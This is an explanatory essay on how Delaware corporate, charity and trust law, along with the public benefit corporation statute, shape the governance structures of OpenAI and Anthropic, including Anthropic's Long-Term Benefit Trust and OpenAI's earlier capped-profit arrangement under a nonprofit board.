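# Corporate law scholarship and the governance structures of OpenAI and Anthropic

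## The law of companies, charities and trusts

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are American artificial intelligence companies that take money from investors while committing themselves to a public mission. Each has built an unusual legal structure to keep itself bound to that mission after taking investment. Law professors and corporate lawyers have advised on these structures, objected to them in letters to state officials and argued about them in journals. Readers need to know the ordinary law of companies, charities and trusts, from which the two companies departed, to judge how much this work mattered.

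The law of companies, charities and trusts concerns people who hold power or property on someone else's behalf, whom lawyers call fiduciaries. In 1943 Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court observed that calling someone a fiduciary only begins the analysis. A court must then ask to whom the person owes a duty, what the duty is, how the person failed in it and what follows from the failure. The Delaware judge Laster (2024) used those questions to decide *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case about Meta, and they work equally well for a charity or a trust.

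### Companies

Under § 101 of the Delaware Code, anyone, wherever they live, can form a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation (the charter) with the state. The corporation may pursue any lawful business and is a legal person separate from its founders. If two bakers form one, it can own the ovens and borrow money in its own name.

Under § 141 of the Delaware Code, a company's board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove them, with or without cause. So an investor who buys 60 percent of the bakery's voting stock can remove both bakers from the board.

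Founders can use the charter to give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. They can also give some shares more votes than others. At the time of the Meta case, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6 percent of the company's equity but controlled a majority of the votes, because his shares carried ten votes each and the public's carried one. Founders have mostly used this freedom to keep power for themselves, but Anthropic used it to give a trust the right to elect directors.

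Directors owe the company and its stockholders two fiduciary duties, loyalty and care, which the State of Delaware explains for lay readers in *The Delaware Way*. Loyalty forbids a director to put her own interests first, so a bakery's director may not make it buy overpriced flour from a mill she owns. Care requires her to inform herself before deciding, for example by looking at a second shop's accounts before voting to buy it. Delaware courts enforce loyalty more strictly than care. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and decided with due care and in good faith. A court finds a breach of care only in cases of gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. Even then, the company's charter can free directors from paying damages,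 though it cannot do so for disloyalty. If most of the board has a conflict, the directors generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the company.

The law therefore gives a well-meaning board considerable discretion. A court is unlikely to rule against directors for spending money on safety research if they can connect it to the company's long-term value. They run a greater legal risk if they admit that the spending will cost the stockholders money and that they intend to do it anyway.

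The best-known case of that kind is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The controlling stockholders of craigslist, the classified-advertising site, wanted to preserve it as a community service and had adopted defences against eBay, a minority stockholder. Chancellor William Chandler held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. Scholars call this rule stockholder primacy, or shareholder primacy.

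David Berger, a corporate lawyer who later helped to design Anthropic's trust, traced the history of stockholder primacy in Delaware law in his essay *In Search of Lost Time*. By his account, no statute requires the rule, charters rarely mention it, and Delaware judges adopted it only in the mid-1980s, during a wave of hostile takeovers and under the influence of academic theories of the firm. In 1946 the chairman of Standard Oil had described his job as balancing the claims of stockholders, employees, customers and the public. Adolf Berle, who had argued the stockholders' side in a famous debate with Merrick Dodd in the 1930s, conceded by the mid-1950s that Dodd had won, at least for the time being. Berger accepts that Delaware judges now follow the rule, but argues that they can change it because judges made it.

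Even without the rule, elections would push directors the same way. In its 2023 announcement of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of its board, Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. Berger quotes a similar view from Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, that it is naive to expect directors elected by stockholders to forgo profits for the public's sake.

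The standard objection concerns harm to outsiders, which economists call a negative externality. A factory that switches to a cheaper and dirtier process keeps the extra profit while its neighbours breathe the smoke. In the Meta case, a stockholder argued that most investors hold shares across the whole economy, so directors who serve "stockholders" must avoid damaging the economy for one company's gain. Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to the stockholders of their own company as investors in that company, a point so basic that earlier judges had not stated it. He added that anyone who prefers a different duty can write it into a charter.

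How far a charter can go is disputed. Laster gives the example of a company whose charter confines it to operating a river ferry. Its directors cannot decide to build a toll bridge instead, however profitable the bridge, and the limit protects the ferry's workers and customers. Stephen Bainbridge, a defender of stockholder primacy, thinks the pursuit of stockholder wealth is inherent in the corporation and doubts that anyone can opt out. If ordinary companies could, he adds, nobody would need the public benefit corporation (PBC), a separate form whose directors must balance stockholders' money against other interests. J. S. Liptrap sides with Laster in *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He notes that the Delaware Supreme Court passed up an opportunity in 2021 to call stockholder primacy mandatory, and that the legislature did not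 override Laster's view while amending the corporate statute in 2024.

Both are arguments from silence, and the 2021 case concerned a different question, whether stockholders can waive their right to a court's valuation of their shares. Laster's remarks were not necessary to his decisions, so they do not bind later judges. Founders who want their mission to survive a lawsuit therefore have good reason to choose the PBC, where a statute settles the point.

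### Charities

Like a business corporation, a nonprofit corporation has a charter and a board, but it has no stockholders. It may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule that the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann called the nondistribution constraint. A nonprofit bakery could spend a surplus on new ovens and decent wages, but not on a dividend.

In a 1980 article that became one of the most cited in American law, Hansmann argued that people choose the nonprofit form because of contract failure, which occurs when buyers cannot judge what they are getting. A patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency cannot shop around, and is somewhat reassured that no owner profits from skimping on treatment. A donor who cannot inspect a laboratory's safety work is in much the same position.

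*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that customers' difficulty judging quality does not fully explain why nonprofits control businesses, since they also control the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture maker IKEA, whose customers can judge the products themselves. The essay's main question is who supervises managers. Stockholders do so because their own money is at stake, but a nonprofit has no stockholders, and its board often chooses its own successors. The essay theorizes that a shared purpose can partly replace stockholder oversight by aligning managers and staff, though it acknowledges that its evidence that such enterprises outperform is largely anecdotal.

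Charities are further constrained by their charitable purpose, a public goal, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, to which the law commits their assets. A bakery can have a charitable purpose if it exists to train former prisoners, but not if it exists merely to sell good bread. A charity's directors cannot simply decide to use its assets for something else.

The former prisoners are unlikely to sue to hold them to it, so in American law the task falls to the state's attorney general, its chief law officer. A California Senate document, citing the state supreme court's 1964 judgment in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, explains that usually no one else is willing to take on the burden of a lawsuit or able to represent the public properly. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising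 charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The California Attorney General's guidance for charities says that the office's investigators and auditors can bring enforcement actions, and that a charity must give 20 days' notice before disposing of substantially all its assets. In Delaware, too, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published by the Delaware Department of Justice, describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

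Scholars have criticised public supervision both for interfering too much and for being too weak. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff argued in a 2008 article that state officials protected poor management and reduced social welfare when they stopped the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company from selling its Hershey stock. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025) that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to their purposes. He proposes that Congress charter the leading AI laboratories instead. OpenAI's case gives some evidence on both criticisms.

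### Trusts

In a trust, one person gives property to a trustee to hold for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. A grandmother might give a bank shares to hold for her grandson's schooling. The bank legally owns the shares, but it must use them for the grandson, and it owes him fiduciary duties much like those of a director. If the bank spends the dividends on itself, he can sue.

Most trusts need beneficiaries because someone must be able to sue to enforce them. English judges settled this in *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804), in which a woman had left money to a bishop for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he approved. The gift failed because its purpose was too loose to count as charitable and no particular person could ask a court to enforce it. American courts adopted the rule along with its main exception, that a charitable trust can do without named beneficiaries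 because the attorney general enforces it on the public's behalf. Courts traditionally refused to treat a trust as binding if its purpose was neither charitable nor tied to particular people, since no one could enforce it. Delaware now permits such purpose trusts, and one of them holds the special class of stock through which Anthropic's trustees elect directors.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors

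Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the most advanced models. They set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped each investor's return and left the nonprofit in control. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In late 2024 Altman explored ending the nonprofit's control. He withdrew that plan in May 2025, and in October 2025 the two attorneys general allowed a revised version in which the nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General (2025) based the state's written agreement with OpenAI on the charity-supervision powers described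 above.

Former OpenAI employees who were worried about AI safety founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware PBC, and it never had a nonprofit parent. Its charter gives its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI, for humanity's good over the long term. Its leaders thought that this form let directors weigh the public interest but gave the public no power over them. The 2021 investment documents therefore provided for a committee that would later choose some directors, and in 2023 the company turned this committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That year it also created a board seat for its later investors to fill.

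Though they started differently, OpenAI and Anthropic both needed more money for research than donors will give, and investors who put in billions expect stock or something close to it. Stockholders ordinarily elect the board, which decides what the mission requires when it conflicts with revenue. OpenAI put a charity in control of the business its investors fund, while Anthropic made a trust a stockholder alongside its investors. Neither the charity nor the trustees answer to stockholders in the usual way, so it is unclear who would correct them if they are careless, captured or wrong.

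### How academic lawyers reached the companies

Some academic lawyers have worked with these two companies as hired counsel, while others have worked from outside, through public letters and testimony. Anthropic's 2023 announcement credits several lawyers with helping to design its trust and look for weaknesses in it: John Morley of Yale Law School; David Berger, Amy Simmerman and others at the firm Wilson Sonsini; and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. In 2025, *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter from law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI.

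Published criticism is the third route, and the hardest to trace to any result. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* opens with Anthropic as its leading example, but it describes the founders as handing control to a "charitable" trust. According to Anthropic, it is a purpose trust whose stock dates from a 2023 funding round and whose power over the board grows in stages. The type of trust matters because a charitable trust would be subject to oversight by an attorney general.

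Three kinds of evidence can indicate that a scholar influenced a provision. A document may record that the scholar helped draft it. The provision may repeat distinctive wording, or an unusual mechanism, from something the scholar had already published or sent, or a person who made the decision may say what prompted it. None is conclusive. A company gains prestige by thanking eminent professors, and an official may name the reason that sounds best. But each is much stronger evidence than the fact that a professor proposed something and a company later did it.

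By this measure Anthropic's acknowledgement is strong evidence, since it records participation in the company's own words, though it does not show who contributed which provision. OpenAI's explanation of its reversal in May 2025 is weaker evidence of the professors' influence. The company said it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the two attorneys general, and it did not mention the letter or any legal scholar.

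Berger's essay on stockholder primacy imagined a "far away world" in which groups other than stockholders might vote for directors, and he later helped to create a trust that elects directors with the public's interests in view. His role in designing the trust is documented. It is reasonable to guess that the trust drew on the essay's idea, but nothing in Anthropic's announcement confirms this.

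## Public benefit corporation charters

Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, the current name of OpenAI's business, are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter (§§ 361 to 368) sets the rules for this form. Under § 361, ordinary corporate law governs a PBC except where the subchapter adds to or changes it, so a PBC's stockholders elect and remove directors as those of any other company do.

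### How Delaware wrote the law and then loosened it

B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies against its own social and environmental standards, campaigned for benefit corporation laws. Maryland passed the first in 2010. Delaware, where most American public companies are incorporated, followed in July 2013. Well over 30 states now have such a law, according to the textbook chapter *Benefit Corporations*.

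The state's press release, Delaware News' *Governor Markell Signs Public Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013), names campaigners, practising lawyers and a judge among those involved in the law. State senator David Sokola sponsored the bill, and no legislator voted against it. Jay Coen Gilbert, a co-founder of B Lab, thanked the State Bar Association and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, for their help. Norman Monhait, chair of the bar's corporation law council, recommended the law to investors. The governor then promoted it in New York with Leo Strine, then head of the Court of Chancery, and Frederick Alexander, a Delaware corporate lawyer. Alexander later became B Lab's head of legal policy and explained the statute to practitioners in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2021). Strine also taught law and wrote for law reviews, but the press release does not credit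 him, or any professor, with a provision.

Delaware's lawyers modified B Lab's model. Other states had generally required companies to measure themselves against an outside standard and publish the result, but Delaware made outside evaluation optional. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, describes the Delaware terms as less onerous, partly for that reason.

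Delaware at first made it hard for existing companies to become PBCs. In 2013 a conversion needed the approval of holders of 90 percent of every class of stock, including stock that ordinarily carried no vote, so one early investor with more than 10 percent of any class could block it. Stockholders who had not voted in favour could demand appraisal, in which a court sets a fair value for their shares and the company must pay it. The legislature cut the requirement to two-thirds of the voting stock in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020, when it also abolished appraisal for these conversions. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the state bar association proposed the 2020 changes. The firm knew of no listed company that had converted before then. Veeva Systems, a software developer, converted in 2021.

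The 2020 amendments that made it easier to become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) also made it easier to stop being one, which matters more to anyone relying on a company's mission. The repealed text, preserved in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, required two-thirds of the voting stock to delete or alter a PBC's stated benefit, or to merge the company into one without the same benefit. Since July 2020 a majority has been enough, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Wilson Sonsini's note to clients discusses only the easier entry. One contributor to the note was Amy Simmerman, whom Anthropic later credited with helping to design its trust. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC both adopted the form after these changes, so neither has operated under the stricter rules.

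Section 363 still bars a nonprofit corporation from merging with a PBC, so OpenAI could not have merged its charity into its business. The nonprofit had to remain a separate entity or give up its control some other way.

### The purpose clause

Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". A PBC's charter must identify at least one specific public benefit and state in its heading that the company is a PBC. A public benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. A bakery, for example, could name training former prisoners, relieving local hunger or preserving old recipes.

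Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsible development" of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and OpenAI Group adopted its nonprofit parent's mission. Both purposes are harder to apply than the bakery's, because anyone can count how many former prisoners the bakery trained last year. Anthropic's directors can justify delaying a model for six months of extra testing as responsible development, or justify releasing it immediately on the grounds that humanity benefits from having a careful developer at the front of the field. The charter's wording doesn't determine which justification is right.

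This breadth may be deliberate. In 2020, Wilson Sonsini advised companies to draft the benefit "with appropriate flexibility and balance", which makes sense for a company that cannot predict its business ten years ahead. But that flexibility also gives a court or a worried employee less to hold the directors to.

### The duty to balance

Under § 365(a), the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute does not rank or weight them. On paper, this gave OpenAI's mission weaker protection than the operating agreement of its earlier for-profit arm, which had put the mission ahead of profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated stronger safety terms than the statute provides.

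Suppose the bakery's board can buy a machine that would add $200,000 a year to profits and remove the need for ten trainees. It may buy the machine, refuse it, or buy a smaller one and keep five trainees. Under § 365(b), the law deems the directors to have met their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that never asked what would happen to the trainees would fail the first condition, and a director who owned the machine's manufacturer would fail the second. Probably no choice about the machine would fail the third.

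The test resembles the business judgment rule, which already protects the directors of ordinary companies. The PBC's advantage is that its directors can openly admit to giving up stockholders' money for the public's sake, which is risky for the directors of an ordinary company. They can record this in the minutes, which would be evidence that they did their job if a stockholder sued.

Section 365(c) further protects directors. Owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. If a director without a conflict fails to balance properly, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter cannot exempt directors from damages for bad faith or disloyalty, so keeping balancing failures out of those categories lets companies exempt directors from damages for them. Before 2020, a PBC had to write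 this exclusion into its charter. The 2020 act made it the default.

Under Section 365(b), directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. The bakery's directors owe no such duty to its trainees, and Anthropic's directors owe none to humanity. The PBC statute does not give any official the enforcement role that the attorney general has over charities.

### The report every two years

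Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and the board's assessment of whether the company succeeded.

The board runs the company, sets the standards for its public benefit and judges whether it has met them. A bakery that trains people for work, for example, could adopt "hours of training offered" as its standard and report success in a year when no trainee found a job. Section 366 allows a charter or bylaws to require more frequent reports, publication of the reports, or certification by an outsider. Founders can use these provisions to make progress on their mission checkable, but the law does not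 require them to.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects a stock market listing to bring out a good deal of information about Anthropic. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an article from November 2026, he predicts that investors will ask questions and that companies will answer partly because they want to be trusted. That seems plausible for finances and for incidents that move the share price, but it is less clear that investors will often ask about harms to other people.

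### Who may sue

Under § 367, stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a stake with a market value of $2 million is enough when that is less than 2 percent, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic was still private in May 2026, when it put its value at $965 billion after a funding round. It began trading that November at a value of $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). The table treats all shares as equally valuable, which is only roughly true of a company with several classes of stock.

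| Company | Value | 2 percent of it | Stake needed to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bakery | $5 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Listed bakery chain | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic, private, May 2026 | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, listed, November 2026 | $2.01 trillion | $40.2 billion | $2 million |

At the offering price of $83 a share, $2 million buys 24,097 shares, about one in every 47,000 sold in the offering. In May only a giant investor or a coalition of large ones could have brought such a suit. By December a well-off individual might be able to, and so might a hundred employees with 241 shares each, since the statute lets plaintiffs combine their holdings. Going public cut the stake needed to enforce this duty by a factor of roughly ten thousand, although most people would expect it to weaken a mission. OpenAI Group has not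 listed its shares, so a plaintiff there still needs 2 percent of the company.

A lawsuit offers a small stockholder limited benefits. Most such suits would be derivative, which means that the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. For those suits, § 327 of the Delaware Code generally requires the plaintiff to have held stock when the directors made the decision, so a campaigner generally cannot buy stock after a reckless product launch in order to contest it. Damages will usually be unavailable for the reasons above, leaving the possibility of a court order and whatever internal documents the case brings to light.

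The 2020 act also tightened the limits on stockholder suits. The earlier wording gave stockholders above the ownership threshold a right to bring a derivative suit. The new wording bars anyone below the threshold from bringing any type of action. Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020) reproduces the bill's official synopsis, which calls the change a clarification. The change at least ruled out the argument that a stockholder below the threshold could bring a suit that wasn't derivative.

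The legislature lets only stockholders enforce the balancing requirement, and they gain financially when directors favor profit. A stockholder who thinks the company spends too much on its mission has a financial reason to sue, but § 365(b) protects the directors against her about as well as it does against anyone. A stockholder has reason to sue for more public benefit only if she cares about it enough to lower the value of her own shares.

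### Whether the form binds anyone

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, then both at Harvard Law School, made the best-known skeptical case in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), which criticized stakeholder governance in general, not only the PBC. The year before, the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, had declared that companies should serve customers, workers and communities as well as stockholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that this changes nothing if directors look after workers only when doing so benefits stockholders in the long run. If directors are supposed to help workers at stockholders' expense, they have no incentive to do it, since stockholders elect them and much of their pay comes in stock. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found that almost none of the companies that answered their inquiries had put the declaration to a board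 vote.

Many American states have statutes that let directors of ordinary companies consider workers and communities when selling the business. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under those statutes. It found that directors had bargained hard for stockholders, and often for executives and themselves, but had secured very little for anyone else.

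Those statutes only permit directors to consider other interests, while § 365 requires them to. In a 2014 article in the *Harvard Business Law Review*, Strine argued that benefit corporation laws give some real force to the idea of doing right, because directors must weigh other interests and stockholders can sue if they don't. But he thought the laws would work only if investors wanted them to. The duty is also closer to permission than the word "shall" suggests, because directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not make an absurd decision.

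In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that the PBC form leaves control with stockholders, much as an ordinary corporation does. They also read the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and judged most of them too vague and aspirational to have legal force. They wrote before OpenAI Group existed, but its purpose and Anthropic's both fit that description well.

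*The Future or Fancy?* (2021), by Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, found that ordinary profit-seeking venture capital firms were investing in PBCs in significant numbers. B Lab data reported by Wilson Sonsini in 2020 showed at least $2.75 billion of investment in benefit corporations. Anthropic has since become a far larger example. It had advertised a price of $70 to $78 a share, as Vonk notes in *Anthropic goes public* (2026), and sold above that range.

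Investors may fund PBCs because they believe a company can keep its mission and still make them rich, in which case the form does no harm to fundraising and may attract customers and staff. Or they may have concluded from § 365 that the form will never cost them anything. Investment alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A discount on PBC shares after a board visibly gave up profit could help distinguish them, but few listed PBCs have been through anything like that. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told *La Nación* that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

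The sale of a company is the best example for defenders of the PBC form. When the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation decides to sell it for cash, the directors must seek the best price reasonably available. Gadinis cites Twitter, whose directors might have doubted that Elon Musk was the right person to run a public forum. In Gadinis's view, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so much higher than their advisers' valuation of the company. The directors of a PBC could have refused for that reason. The board of an AI company would face the same choice if it feared what a rich bidder would do with its models, and the difference between the two forms could then be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

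The directors of a PBC could also have said yes, and § 365(b) would have protected them just as well. Both sides can be right, because Bebchuk and Tallarita's claim is about what directors will want to do and the defenders' claim is about what directors will be able to do if they want to. The PBC form removes a legal excuse for abandoning the mission but leaves the choice to the board. The outcome therefore depends mostly on who elects the directors, which the form leaves open and Anthropic's trust was meant to address.

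Anthropic nonetheless treats the PBC rules as a last line of defence. In its filing for the stock market listing, the company considered what would happen if someone not bound by its mission acquired the trust's special stock. According to Reuters' account of the filing, which appears in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. However, those provisions would be at their weakest if a holder indifferent to the mission elected the directors.

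Under § 368, the PBC provisions do not affect any rule of law that applies to other corporations. A court could therefore hardly use them to narrow what an ordinary charter may do, although it might still be persuaded by Stephen Bainbridge's argument that the PBC's existence counts against putting a mission first in an ordinary charter.

### xAI gives up the form

Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada's terms looked stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder's *xai follows openai and anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to have an outsider assess its performance every year and had to publish a report.

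xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on a CNBC report and state records, notes that Musk was then suing OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding mission. A summary of the CNBC report on Dailymotion adds that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the filing, and that xAI never published the impact reports expected of such companies. In May 2025, Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court papers against OpenAI. The detail about the impact reports should be treated with some caution because the summary is brief and second-hand, but Nevada's public records show the change of status.

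The episode is weak evidence about § 365, because Delaware law did not govern xAI's duties and no one asked a court to enforce them. It does show that a stricter statute achieves little when one person controls the company. Requiring an outside assessment helps only if someone notices when it is missing, and a required vote does not stop an owner who holds enough votes to pass the measure.

A Delaware PBC can give up that status by amending its charter, which requires a proposal from the board and approval by a majority of the voting stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the voting power, so under the statute's default terms they could approve the amendment without other stockholders. They would still need directors willing to propose it, and at both Anthropic and OpenAI Group, a body without an ordinary investor's interest in profit has a large say in choosing the directors.

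## OpenAI's capped-profit company under a nonprofit board

Before OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its investors could not vote for directors. The board of the charity that controlled the business chose its own successors.

OpenAI (2019) announced the structure in a post by co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and its leaders knew of no existing legal form that would let them raise the money and keep the mission first. They called the new structure a "capped-profit" company.

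### Who controlled the business

The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner of a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, and the limited partners contribute money but ordinarily have no say in management. OpenAI's investors and employees were limited partners, so the nonprofit's directors could run the business through the general partner, however much money the others put in.

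Microsoft's later investments added another company, OpenAI Global, LLC, to the structure. By 2023 Microsoft owned 49 percent of it, and the other 51 percent belonged to a holding company in which the nonprofit, the employees and the other investors had stakes. OpenAI GP LLC was the manager, so the nonprofit still had control. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a critical study from Harvard Law School, date OpenAI Global to 2019. OpenAI (2025), in a court filing against Elon Musk, dates it to December 28, 2022. The later date is more likely right, because Microsoft made its largest investment a few weeks afterward.

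The fullest legal account of this chain comes from *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024), by three scholars of nonprofit law, Ellen Aprill of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles and Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of UCLA. They inferred from OpenAI's tax filings that the nonprofit's ownership interest was 50 percent or less. The nonprofit held control as general partner and manager, and would have kept it even with a tiny share of the profits.

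The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose. Investors and employees had to accept this in writing. Their paperwork opened with a large purple box stating that the mission came first, that the partnership might never make a profit, and that the general partner could reinvest all its cash in research. The later company's agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

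Delaware permits this because it lets the parties to a partnership or a limited liability company rewrite the fiduciary duties between them, which corporations can do only in part. OpenAI's directors could openly put their mission ahead of investors, which craigslist's directors could not do. Fried and Reiter conclude that no fiduciary duty stopped OpenAI's directors from harming investors.

Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company at any one time. Directors without stakes were the only ones who could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors.

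### The cap in numbers

OpenAI promised its investors and employees profits up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit owned everything beyond that. OpenAI negotiated the multiple separately with each limited partner. The limit was 100 times for first-round investors, and OpenAI expected to set it lower in later rounds.

Suppose an investor put in $1 billion at the 100-times limit and, for simplicity, that only she and the nonprofit had a claim on the profits. She could receive at most $100 billion.

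| Total profits paid out | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $0 |
| $150 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

In the first row the investor loses half her money and has no claim on anyone for the rest. In the next two the nonprofit gets nothing. An investor who received the full $100 billion after ten years would have earned about 58 percent a year, and one who waited twenty years about 26 percent. TechCrunch pointed out when it reported the change in 2019 that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied, and that some people worried OpenAI would end up much like any other AI startup. Financially, the worry was reasonable, because a 100-times cap matters only if the company becomes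 extremely profitable. OpenAI expected that it would, and spoke of creating "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

No investor is known to have put in $1 billion on those terms. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so at 100 times the investment it could have paid out at most a little over $10 billion. Microsoft's limits were lower multiples of what it invested. According to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, a dossier that cites an order from the court hearing Musk's case, Microsoft's returns were limited to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023, for a total of $92 billion.

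The $60 billion limit was also due to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. If the increases compound, the limit would pass $120 billion after the fourth, and a stake growing by less than 20 percent a year would never reach it. Such a limit constrains an investor who gets paid quickly much more than one who waits.

In a Stanford talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Sutskever compared OpenAI's equity to a bond. A bond ends once the borrower has repaid it, and OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid its investors and employees. The comparison describes the cap on returns well but the rest of the arrangement poorly. A bondholder can sue over a missed payment, whereas OpenAI's investors had agreed that the company had no obligation to pay them. How the investors ranked against one another is not public because Delaware does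 not require such companies to file their operating agreements.

Until an investor reaches the cap, she wants profits as much as any other investor does. The cap determined who would eventually get the money, but it gave nobody a reason to delay a risky product. OpenAI relied on the board to do that.

### What would happen at AGI

By OpenAI's definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at most work of economic value. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, explains that the nonprofit's board would decide if and when OpenAI had built one. At the time, OpenAI described its licence to Microsoft as covering only technology short of AGI, so the board could deny Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to the company's most valuable systems by declaring that AGI had arrived.

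People could disagree for years about what the definition means by "most" valuable work, and about whether a system outperforms humans if it still needs someone to check it. Letting directors without a financial stake decide whether a system met the definition was probably the most important thing the conflict rules did. OpenAI went further in its founding principles. It was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize.

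### What nonprofit law required

American law allows a charity to own a business. If the charity shares the business with investors, it has to show that the venture serves its charitable purpose and that any private gain is incidental. For example, a charity that trains former prisoners in a bakery could take on an investor to open a larger one. It would struggle to meet that requirement if the investor could then close the training programme to raise profits.

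Aprill and colleagues use a 2004 ruling to explain how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies this. A university and a company that made interactive training videos had set up a joint venture to train teachers. Each owned half and chose three of the six directors. The university alone approved the curriculum, the materials, the instructors and the standard for passing, and all contracts had to be at fair market prices. The IRS decided that the venture did not endanger the university's tax exemption. In 2003, a federal appeals court considered the case of a Texas hospital charity that had put all its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit company. The court wrote that it would presume such a partnership furthers the charity's purpose if the charity keeps control.

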